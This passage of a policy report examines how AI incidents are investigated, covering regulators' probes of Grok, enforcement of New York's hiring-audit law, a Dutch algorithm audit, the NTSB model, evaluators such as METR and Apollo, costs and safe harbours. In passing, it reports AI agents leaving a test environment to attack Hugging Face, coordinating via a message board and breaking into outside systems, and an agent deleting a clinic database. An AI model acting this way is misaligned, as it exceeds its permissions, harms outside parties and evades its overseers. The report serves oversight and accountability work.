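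The images can show what Grok produced, but the Commission also has to find out what risks X considered beforehand. The DSA requires large platforms to assess risks before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. If X hands over an assessment, investigators should check that nobody wrote or changed it after the scandal. The file's edit history and emails in which staff discussed it before the launch would help. The Commission can also inspect X's premises, interview people who consent, and fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

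In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It can demand information and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. In February, Ofcom said that the way the Act treats chatbots prevented it from investigating images that people created in the separate Grok app. The same model could produce the same illegal images on X, where Ofcom could investigate them. There is a similar dispute over whether EU reporting duties cover a model that its developer is still testing.

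French prosecutors used more forceful methods. They widened an existing criminal inquiry into X to include the Grok images, and searched the company's Paris offices on 3 February. They also summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. Investigators choose which files to take in a search, so they depend less on the company's staff than with an information request. But a search in Paris may produce little evidence about how Grok works if the engineers and servers are in the United States.

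By early February all three authorities had taken steps to secure evidence, but none had yet made a finding about Grok. They did not need a report from X to learn about the problem, because many of the images were public.

### Two reviews of the same companies in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law requires employers to publish this ratio but does not set a minimum.

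The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), and penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how well the department had used its powers between July 2023 and June 2025.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and the public posting of results (Timko and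 Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

If all 17 were real violations, the department had found at most about 6% of them. But they were only potential violations, and one company could have had several, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The department declined to investigate all of them fully.

Both reviews covered bias audits that employers had already published, so better access does not seem to explain the difference. DLA Piper reports that the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A regulator with legal powers and adequate documents can therefore still miss most of the problems if its staff don't follow a careful procedure.

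The list of companies also could not include employers that used a hiring tool but published no bias audit, because it came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that identified employers with published audits. The auditors tried to find such employers through federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which was sensible because the most serious violators may leave no audit to check.

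The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but it had received only two about automated hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). To find out why, the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with made-up complaints. Operators misrouted 75% of the test calls, so those calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

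Given the results of these calls, the low number of complaints is very weak evidence that employers were complying. Even a perfect helpline would miss many cases, because rejected applicants may not know that software was involved in the decision. The department nonetheless told the auditors that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

The Comptroller's auditors interviewed officials, read policies, made the test calls and reviewed the published bias audits, but they did not run the hiring tools. They could establish that the city had enforced a disclosure law badly, but not whether any tool had discriminated against an applicant. To determine whether a tool had discriminated, investigators would need the applicants' data and the tool's scores, and preferably the tool itself.

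The department fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to use more technical expertise, monitor whether employers renew their bias audits every year, and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. It cited limited resources as a reason for relying on complaints. WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that the department had more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis, so that argument is weaker now.

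### Nine government algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and operations, audits the ministries' annual reports every year (Irrgang, 2021, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*). In 2022 it reviewed nine algorithms in detail as part of this yearly work, so its auditors did not have to wait for a complaint or an incident.

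According to the Court's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the auditors chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. They also sought a mix of policy areas and technical designs. Because they deliberately looked for risky cases, the share that failed cannot be taken as the failure rate for the whole government.

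The auditors had a list of risks, each with a question to answer. The questions covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and the management of computer systems, and ethical principles were part of all four. For example, one question was whether the organisation keeps logs so that it can tell when someone changed the algorithm. Another was whether it compares the inputs with the outputs to confirm that the system processed every case.

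Each organisation had to explain how it controlled these risks and support its answers with documents. The auditors also interviewed staff and inspected the models. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and discussed the ratings with the wider team. If a control was ineffective, the auditors rated the remaining risk as high by default, but they could lower that rating if the context or another safeguard justified it. The organisations could comment and send more documents before the ratings became final. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important point.

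| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing agency | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Met the requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Flags welfare payments for municipalities to check | Met the requirements |
| Enterprise agency | Scores businesses' applications for pandemic support | Failed, mainly on computer controls |
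| Benefits office | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on computer controls |
| Social insurance bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on computer controls |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several points |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several points |
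| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points |

The most common failure, found at six organisations, was not knowing whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to the staff who needed it. Some organisations also treated the absence of error messages as proof that a system had processed everything correctly. That check would miss an application that disappears without causing an error.

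The identity data office had outsourced its photograph checker without clear agreements about how it should work. The office could not tell which characteristics the software used or whether it still worked properly. The auditors warned that the software might reject photographs of people of some nationalities more often, but did not establish that it did. The police used historical crime data without checking for bias, although the data might partly reflect where officers had patrolled most heavily.

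The Court's auditors treated a risk as high if an agency or its supplier could not produce evidence that a safeguard worked. This is a good rule for assessing AI developers too, because a company then gains nothing by keeping poor records. However, an algorithm that failed the audit had inadequate controls and had not necessarily harmed anyone.

The Court left out algorithms that were no longer in use. One was a model that the benefits office had used until July 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority had found that its use of nationality was discriminatory. Leaving out retired algorithms made sense in a review of current practice, but it would be a serious mistake after an AI incident, because the company may have just switched off the system that investigators most need to examine.

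The Netherlands Court of Audit could not fine anyone. After its findings, the state secretary for digitalisation asked information and privacy officers in the ministries whether the six algorithms could stay in use, and they judged the risks sufficiently under control for the time being. Several of the audited organisations disputed the Court's conclusions. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the replies of the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying and pointed out that its criteria came from existing laws and technical standards.

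The audit influenced later policy. The government said in written answers to parliament, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official publications service, that it planned a framework for using algorithms that would draw partly on the Court's criteria. But a broader audit in October 2024 found that many systems still lacked basic checks. That audit covered 70 organisations, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. They were using or had tested 433 AI systems. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that about half of the systems had not had a proper risk assessment and only 5% were in the official register.

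The two audits covered different systems, so comparing them does not show whether practice improved. The count of 433 relies on the organisations' own reports, so it would be too low if any of them forgot or hid a system.

### What exposed the problems

| Case | What exposed the problem | What official powers added |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | The full video and contact between agencies | A duty to describe the whole crash, and penalties for the omission |
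| Waymo | A news report and the school district's footage | Detailed questions to the company and a recall |
| Grok | Images that anyone could see on X | Preservation of internal files, and a search in France |
| New York | A second review of the same companies, and test calls | Access to the city's officials and records |
| Netherlands | A planned audit | Documents, interviews and inspection of the models |

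Requiring companies to provide information worked best when investigators had other evidence to check it against. Cruise was legally required to report its crash, but it filed two reports that left out the most important fact. NHTSA could prove the omission because it had the video. In Austin, the district's footage similarly provided a check on Waymo's claim that it had fixed its software.

Outside complaints were very useful in Austin, where the school district had footage and a direct way to reach the company and the regulator, but nearly useless in New York, where applicants had little evidence and most of the test calls didn't reach the right place. An authority that depends on complaints should therefore test its own reporting system before it treats a lack of complaints as good news.

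### Which lessons fail to carry over to frontier models

NHTSA's staff could watch the whole Cruise video and understand what had happened. A developer with a set of transcripts as large as OpenAI's could hand over every one but leave the important episode out of its written report, and officials might take months to find that episode in the transcripts.

Public evidence is also much less likely when an agent breaks its limits inside a developer's test environment, because there may be no victim or outside witness. By contrast, the Cruise car hit someone on a city street, school buses had cameras, and X users could see Grok's images. Hugging Face had its own logs only because OpenAI's agents had left OpenAI's test environment.

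The Dutch auditors could inspect most of the nine algorithms and explain broadly how they worked. Seven were technically simple, and neither of the two complex ones made decisions automatically. Inspecting a frontier model's weights would not give auditors a comparable explanation. The Dutch checks on who could access or change a system would still work well for a frontier model, and they would help establish whether investigators have received the model involved in the incident.

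New York's auditors could repeat the city's review because they had public documents and a law with specific requirements. Outsiders could rarely repeat an audit of a frontier developer, because they would usually have only a redacted copy. The test calls would be easier to replicate. California lets the public report critical safety incidents, so a state auditor could submit several invented reports and see whether they reach someone who can assess them. A senior official should know about the exercise in advance, in case emergency staff start responding to a fictitious incident.

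A retention order like the Commission's would be especially valuable after a frontier AI incident, but the Commission issued it under a law for online platforms. OpenAI's internal ExploitGym test was not a platform, so the Commission could not use that power to stop OpenAI from deleting the test's transcripts or retiring the model.

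## Who should investigate, and what staff and independence do they need?

No organisation yet has both the legal power and the technical staff to investigate a serious AI incident inside a developer. Regulators can compel evidence but employ few people who understand frontier models. Many who do work for groups such as METR, which can investigate only if the developer invites them. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Arnold and Llerena made this point about US agencies in The Guardian in September 2026. It also applies to Europe, though less strongly. The most workable arrangement is probably a public body that opens the investigation, demands the evidence and publishes the result, but hires outside evaluators for some of the technical work.

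### The candidates

| Candidate | Power over a developer | Skills | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators, such as NHTSA | Strong within their sector | Know the industry and its usual accidents | An internal test like ExploitGym belongs to no sector |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and model access | Just over 40 people in its safety unit | It would sometimes have to judge its own supervision |
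| National AI institutes, such as UK AISI | Little or none | Used to testing unreleased models | Access depends on agreements with developers |
| State offices and attorneys general | Incident reports, and subpoenas under general law | Mostly legal | Few AI specialists |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | None | Strong on AI agents | The developer has to invite them |
| Commercial security and audit firms | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on forensics and record-keeping | The client pays |

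Sector regulators are the natural choice when AI fails inside a product they already oversee. NHTSA already knew what a crash report should contain, which an AI evaluator would have had to learn. For an incident inside a developer's own test environment, the EU AI Office has the best legal powers but too few staff. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, writes that the office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, and that private non-profits are helping. One Founders Pledge grant gives $500,000 to a team at FAR.AI developing tests of manipulative behaviour for the office to use. Founders Pledge was asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. But the office also pays METR for technical help with assessing whether developers could lose control of their models, which suggests the shortage is real.

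The national institutes have more experience of testing models, but they mostly need developers' consent. Perez notes that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. An institute can also be involved in an incident itself. UK AISI investigated agents that had acted against real people during one of its own tests, but an independent investigation would have to be done by another body.

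New York's new office, DIGIT, will monitor incidents and enforce the RAISE Act, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Matias and Zhang point out that no standards yet exist for analysing an AI incident afterwards, so two competent offices could examine the same event and produce reports that can't be compared.

Congress is another possible investigator. METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures, with a view to regulation. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas and are well placed to ask why several companies had similar incidents within weeks of each other, but they are poorly equipped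 to rerun a model or search a million log entries.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, says the licensed private verifiers in Obernolte and Trahan's bill would report to CAISI at least twice a year. It argues that funding CAISI to run the tests itself would not be enough, because adequate safety tests do not exist yet and several groups need to develop them quickly. That is a decent argument for competition in testing models before release, but a weaker one for competition in investigating incidents, because the basic methods of preserving logs and interviewing staff are already well established.

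Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue more broadly for outside institutions. They say that if OpenAI or Anthropic had not told the public about their hacking incidents, no independent institution would have discovered them. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers. The claim is slightly overstated for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI came forward. It is much more convincing for an incident with no outside victim.

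### Pay and hiring

METR's advertisement for an incident investigator, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, offers between $402,048 and $578,583 a year. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, and UK AISI advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 in 2025. Government jobs have other attractions, including legal powers, but a public body would struggle to recruit a whole team with these skills.

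Even METR, on these salaries, cannot hire enough people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article, puts its staff at 35. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR would like to be many times larger and could raise the money, but could not find the people. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay roughly 145 investigators for a year at the midpoint of the advertised range, about $490,000, if METR spent it on nothing else.

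METR has been recruiting from PhD programmes and turning contractors into employees, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Its website now lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, including Ryan Greenblatt, who represented Redwood Research in the OpenAI investigation. METR and Redwood, the investigation's two parent organisations, are therefore less separate than they were. In a field this small, a new government body that hired ten experienced investigators would probably take several of them from the evaluators it hoped to work with. Seconding model specialists for a few months at a time would do less damage, and a permanent public staff could handle evidence, interviews and legal demands.

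### What one investigation needs

In its advertisement, METR asks for experience of severe security incidents, good knowledge of cloud systems, an understanding of how developers train models, and clear writing. It lists experience of formal investigations, such as those into transport accidents, only as an advantage. That is reasonable for an organisation that works by invitation, but a public investigator would need staff with more legal and interviewing expertise, because companies may contest its demands and findings.

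The earlier example of the dental clinics' deleted database gives an idea of how the work divides:

- A machine learning specialist reruns the agent with and without the false remark that the database was a test copy.
- A forensic specialist copies the logs and finds the engineer's session from the day before.
- A lawyer drafts the demand for records, deals with claims of privilege and protects patients' data.
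- Someone who knows clinic software explains which commands a booking agent would normally need, and what losing the bookings meant for patients.
- An interviewer asks the engineer and the engineer's manager, separately, who approved the administrator rights.

One person can do two of these jobs, and two or three people could probably finish the clinics' case in a couple of weeks. Investigating an incident at a frontier developer takes more staff time. METR used one person for three weeks to test part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR and Redwood used two people for three weeks to test OpenAI's. METR's advertisement describes incident investigations by teams of two to five people working inside a developer for up to several weeks.

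A team of five working for eight weeks, the initial length of METR's agreement with Anthropic, therefore seems about right for a serious case. Salaries would total about $380,000 at METR's pay rates. Computing costs are harder to estimate. The analysis of about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 of credits, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, reading 10,000 long transcripts as thoroughly would cost about $3 million, although a cheaper model could first discard the irrelevant ones. A fair guess for the whole investigation is $1 million to $4 million, excluding any retraining of the model. A smaller incident with good logs would cost far less to investigate.

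### Who pays, and who is allowed to say no

Financial auditors have dealt with similar conflicts of interest for decades. The companies they check pay them, so the law limits their other dealings with those companies. The table compares the published policies of METR and Apollo Research with the EU's rules for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Statutory auditors in the EU |
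|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, plus some government money | The developer, at market rates | The audited company |
| Can pay depend on the result? | It takes no money from AI companies | No | No |
| Other benefits from the company | Free use of AI models, including for METR's own research | No separate grants or investments | Only trivial gifts; the law bans some other services and caps fees for the rest |
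| Personal interests | It refuses donations from staff of frontier AI companies | Staff with a financial interest stand aside | Auditors cannot hold shares in the company |
| Who checks the checker | No regulator | No regulator | A public authority inspects the firm |

Apollo Research and METR have chosen different sources of funding. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in an established industry, while METR prefers to depend on donors. METR's approach is better for investigating incidents because it cannot lose a paying client over a critical report. It could still lose access, which would leave it with little to investigate.

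Free credits are the weak point in METR's policy. If Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had worked full time from their first evening at OpenAI until publication four weeks later, their salaries at the advertised rate would have totaled about $113,000. The computing that OpenAI donated was worth more than three times as much. Using a company's equipment to examine its records is fairly harmless, since financial auditors also work on their clients' premises. The free tokens that METR uses for its other research and engineering are more of a problem, because they are a continuing benefit that a developer could withdraw. METR discloses them, which helps, and with $71 million in commitments it could also pay for them.

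People also move between developers and evaluators. Barnes used to work at OpenAI. When she left, she signed a release with a non-disparagement clause, which she says is probably unenforceable, based on later legal advice. She has since sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest. She was right to do so, but it was her own decision. Under EU law, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must wait two years before taking a senior post there. A similar rule for AI would also need to cover people who move from developers to evaluators, since an investigator's former colleagues may be the people who ignored an alert.

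Auditors also worry about reviewing their own work, and METR had a conflict of this kind that has received little attention. On 26 June 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. About two weeks later, agents running on that model joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's evaluation may have been sound, but if the August investigators had asked whether earlier outside testing should have detected the behaviour, they would have had to review that evaluation. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't include that question.

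Long relationships can have a similar effect. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025 and is now investigating the company's four incidents. It has still published weaknesses in both companies' monitoring. EU law normally requires a listed company to change its audit firm after ten years and the lead partner after seven. Changing organisations would be difficult when so few can do the work, but METR could at least staff an incident investigation with people who had not worked on that developer's earlier reviews.

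The choice of investigator matters at least as much as the money. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to METR's involvement, and either could have chosen someone else or nobody. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators inside the companies, and Perez records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Embedded evaluators could save logs within hours of an incident, but unless the law protects their access, a company can still end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Perez argues for an enforceable right of access for both authorities and independent evaluators.

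The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer is the harshest critic of the August investigation. His *METR DFIR Role* (2026) compares METR to a Boeing lobbyist wearing a crash investigator's badge, because OpenAI controlled the premises, the data, the computing and the redactions. These facts are mostly right, but they come largely from the investigators' own report, and that openness weakens the comparison to a lobbyist. His criticism of METR's competence is stronger. He says that someone used a key stolen from METR to spend roughly $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. An organisation that wants custody of developers' most sensitive records should be able to detect such misuse sooner.

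### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

Boeing takes part in official crash investigations, under rules that limit what it can do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulation of airlines. In 2024, it had around 400 staff and a budget of about $140 million.

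After a major crash, the NTSB sends a team under an investigator-in-charge. The team secures the wreckage and recorders, and splits into groups for subjects such as engines, maintenance and air traffic control. The board can inspect records, question witnesses and issue subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce.

The NTSB then invites "parties" to join the groups: organisations whose staff or products were involved and that can supply technical experts, typically the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, takes part by right. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. The parties help to establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but they do not take part when the NTSB's staff analyse the evidence or the board votes on the probable cause.

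The NTSB identifies causes and recommends changes. It does not assign blame, and it cannot fine anyone. Federal law prevents people from using the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, in a civil lawsuit for damages. A company therefore has less reason to treat every technical discussion as preparation for a trial. An injured passenger can still sue, using the investigators' factual reports and independently gathered evidence.

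The investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX 9 that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024 shows a benefit and a risk of the party system. The NTSB needed Boeing's engineers to explain how the factory worked, but that June, Boeing shared unpublished details of the investigation with journalists. The board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena the company to a hearing. A subpoena could not recover some of the evidence, because Boeing had made no record of the panel's removal at the factory months earlier and its system had since recorded over the security video.

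Under an AI version, the parties to the Hugging Face investigation could have included OpenAI as the developer, Hugging Face as the victim, and the company that built the test. Hugging Face's engineers could have compared OpenAI's transcripts with their own logs, and might have explained why the two published reports disagree about the number of credentials. The investigation would still have needed OpenAI's engineers, because nobody else knew how the prototype's systems fitted together. The important change is that OpenAI could have commented on the conclusions but would not have decided which questions the investigators asked or what they published.

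Some features of the NTSB model would transfer less easily to AI. Airlines must install flight recorders that meet detailed standards, whereas AI developers largely choose what their systems log. The NTSB also hands the lead to the FBI if a crash appears to be a deliberate crime. An attack by AI agents that nobody instructed looks like a crime to the victim and an accident to the developer, so Congress would have to specify which agency leads. The board's independence from the White House also has limits, since President Trump removed one of its members in 2025.

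### The main proposals

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body on this model. It would have its own technical staff, power to compel documents and testimony, and the ability to hire experts such as METR. It would investigate only after a defined trigger and would have to keep to the incident in question.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent investigation agency. The agency would receive three kinds of report: mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and groups not covered by the mandatory rules, and reports from the public. A central authority would set minimum requirements, which individual agencies could adapt to medicine, transport or finance. The paper cites healthcare as a warning because voluntary reporting there missed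 incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

Aviation offers some evidence for collecting reports from several groups. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added detail to another 7%. AI reporting would probably catch a much smaller share of incidents, because an agent that exceeds its permissions may leave no obvious sign, whereas a bird strike marks the aircraft.

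GovAI's September 2026 brief is the most closely tailored to recent incidents. It makes seven recommendations, and the Hugging Face case gives a rough idea of what each might have changed.

| Recommendation | Possible effect in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials might have learned of the security alert on 27 June |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The prototype's part in the attack would clearly have counted in Europe |
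| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI could not have declined one |
| Make agents easier to attribute | Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI's agents on its own |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | More transcripts from before 7 July might have reached the investigators |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from reporting the first warnings |
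| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | Someone outside OpenAI would have tested its repairs |

The third and fifth recommendations should be adopted together, because an investigator who has full powers but arrives after the logs have expired is in much the same position as the NTSB when it looked for Boeing's missing paperwork. The fourth recommendation is the hardest to put into law, because an agent that has exceeded its limits may also stop identifying itself.

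The Frontier Model Forum would put much less into law. It wants narrow reporting rules and favours confidential sharing between companies. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities such as autonomous action. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. In May 2026 the Forum reported that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief did not describe any.

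Such sharing can be useful, especially for warnings that other developers need the same day. It cannot replace an investigation, because each company decides what to tell its competitors and nobody checks what it says. The Forum is right, though, that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. California's office could receive many more reports and still have nobody able to examine a transcript.

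None of these national arrangements would settle who leads when an incident crosses borders. In aviation, an international convention normally gives the lead to the country where the crash happened. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's home country, can send representatives. This works because the wreckage is usually in the country that leads. In the German wiki case, a similar rule would have put Germany in charge, although OpenAI held nearly all the evidence in the United States. A better rule might give the lead to the country that can compel the developer to hand over evidence, and guarantee the affected country's investigators a place on the team and access to the same records.

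### Cost and overlapping investigations

A national body with 50 investigators would pay about $25 million a year in salaries at METR's rates. If they worked in teams of five and spent half their time on eight-week investigations, they could complete about 30 a year. Computing, at $1 million to $3 million for each difficult case, could easily double or triple the total. The total would still be less than the NTSB's budget, and a levy on the largest developers could cover it, as long as the body, not the companies, decided how to spend the money.

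The number of cases is a more serious constraint. METR's May 2026 risk report alone contained 44, and mandatory reporting of near misses would produce many more. The body would have to decline most cases. It would investigate an event if it caused serious harm, reached an outside organisation, or suggested a failure that other developers might share. It should also investigate a few randomly chosen cases that companies reported as minor, to check that they were not describing serious events as trivial.

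Overlapping investigations are already a problem. The European Commission, at least two state attorneys general and members of Congress have all sought information about recent incidents, and each request takes time from engineers who are also trying to fix the fault. Arnold and Llerena would limit investigations to one agency with priority over others. The NTSB has priority over other federal agencies' investigations, but those agencies can still make their own inquiries. The same arrangement would suit AI. The lead body would preserve one complete set of evidence, which other authorities could request under their own powers. This arrangement would not bind the European Commission, which would need a separate agreement.

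### Secrecy

Developers would worry about a public body holding their transcripts and training records. Federal law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. Congress could treat agents' chains of thought the same way, letting investigators quote what they need while the full text stays confidential. The investigators would then choose the excerpts, instead of accepting the developer's limit as METR and Redwood had to.

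The investigating body would also need tight internal controls. METR's researchers refer to unreleased models only by codename. A government agency could do the same, and it should also bar investigators for a year or two from working for competitors of the company they examined.

### Fear of penalties and safe harbours

Companies may report less if a report can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that a single system seldom works both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible, because the two aims require different designs. They suggest separate systems where policymakers want both. Matias and Zhang think New York's law already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file.

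A safe harbour is a promise to waive or reduce a company's penalty if it meets certain conditions. The danger is that a careless company could report an incident and escape the consequences. Aviation handles this risk fairly well. Pilots can send confidential reports of mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they do so within ten days, the FAA will normally waive any fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years.

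An AI safe harbour could use similar limits. It would cover prompt reports of near misses and minor incidents, as long as the company preserved its records and answered follow-up questions truthfully. A company would lose the protection if it had known of the same fault and did not fix it. The protection should apply only to regulators' penalties, and only to what the company reported. Victims could still sue and obtain the logs.

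OpenAI's security alert of 27 June is a good test of these conditions. If OpenAI had reported the agents' message board that week and stopped the test to investigate, it would have deserved protection. If it had reported the board but continued the test, the protection should have ended when the agents used a similar board to organise the attack on Hugging Face. A company that never notices the alert is a harder case, because a safe harbour gives it no reason to improve its monitoring. Lawmakers would therefore also have to penalise developers that fail to detect what a competent one would have found.

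## How do developers, lawmakers and the public respond to outside findings?

Developers have mostly responded to outside findings by offering outsiders more access, but they have been slower to let anyone confirm that they fixed the problems. Congress has held a hearing and sent letters, but no federal law yet requires American developers to accept independent investigations. Surveys suggest that the public distrusts AI companies and wants independent testing, though the surveys described below predate the Hugging Face attack.

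### Anthropic lets METR in

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic had first missed one of them and found it only in August, about seven months after it happened. That incident took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If METR's eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended in early November, unless the two sides extended them. METR lists no report on the four incidents among its updates to 5 November, but the list omits some of its other work.

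Anthropic offered much more in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Сизов also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

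Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. As written, these terms are a large improvement on those of the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI could remove anything not already public.

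Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison only partly holds, because a bank cannot remove its examiners. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to be seen cooperating. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and gave safety a lot of space in its investor presentation.

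Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, far more than METR's $71 million in commitments. Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

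### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would also embed evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

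The agreement with Apollo is the best documented of the four, which makes it the easiest to compare with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether its safeguards would notice |
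| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Reports | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | Categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
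| What staff tell the evaluators | Anthropic encourages staff to share | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

The rule in the last row keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass its managers. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager knew a training task rewarded agents for getting round a check. Apollo might find the faulty task in the training data, but the data wouldn't show what the manager knew. If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

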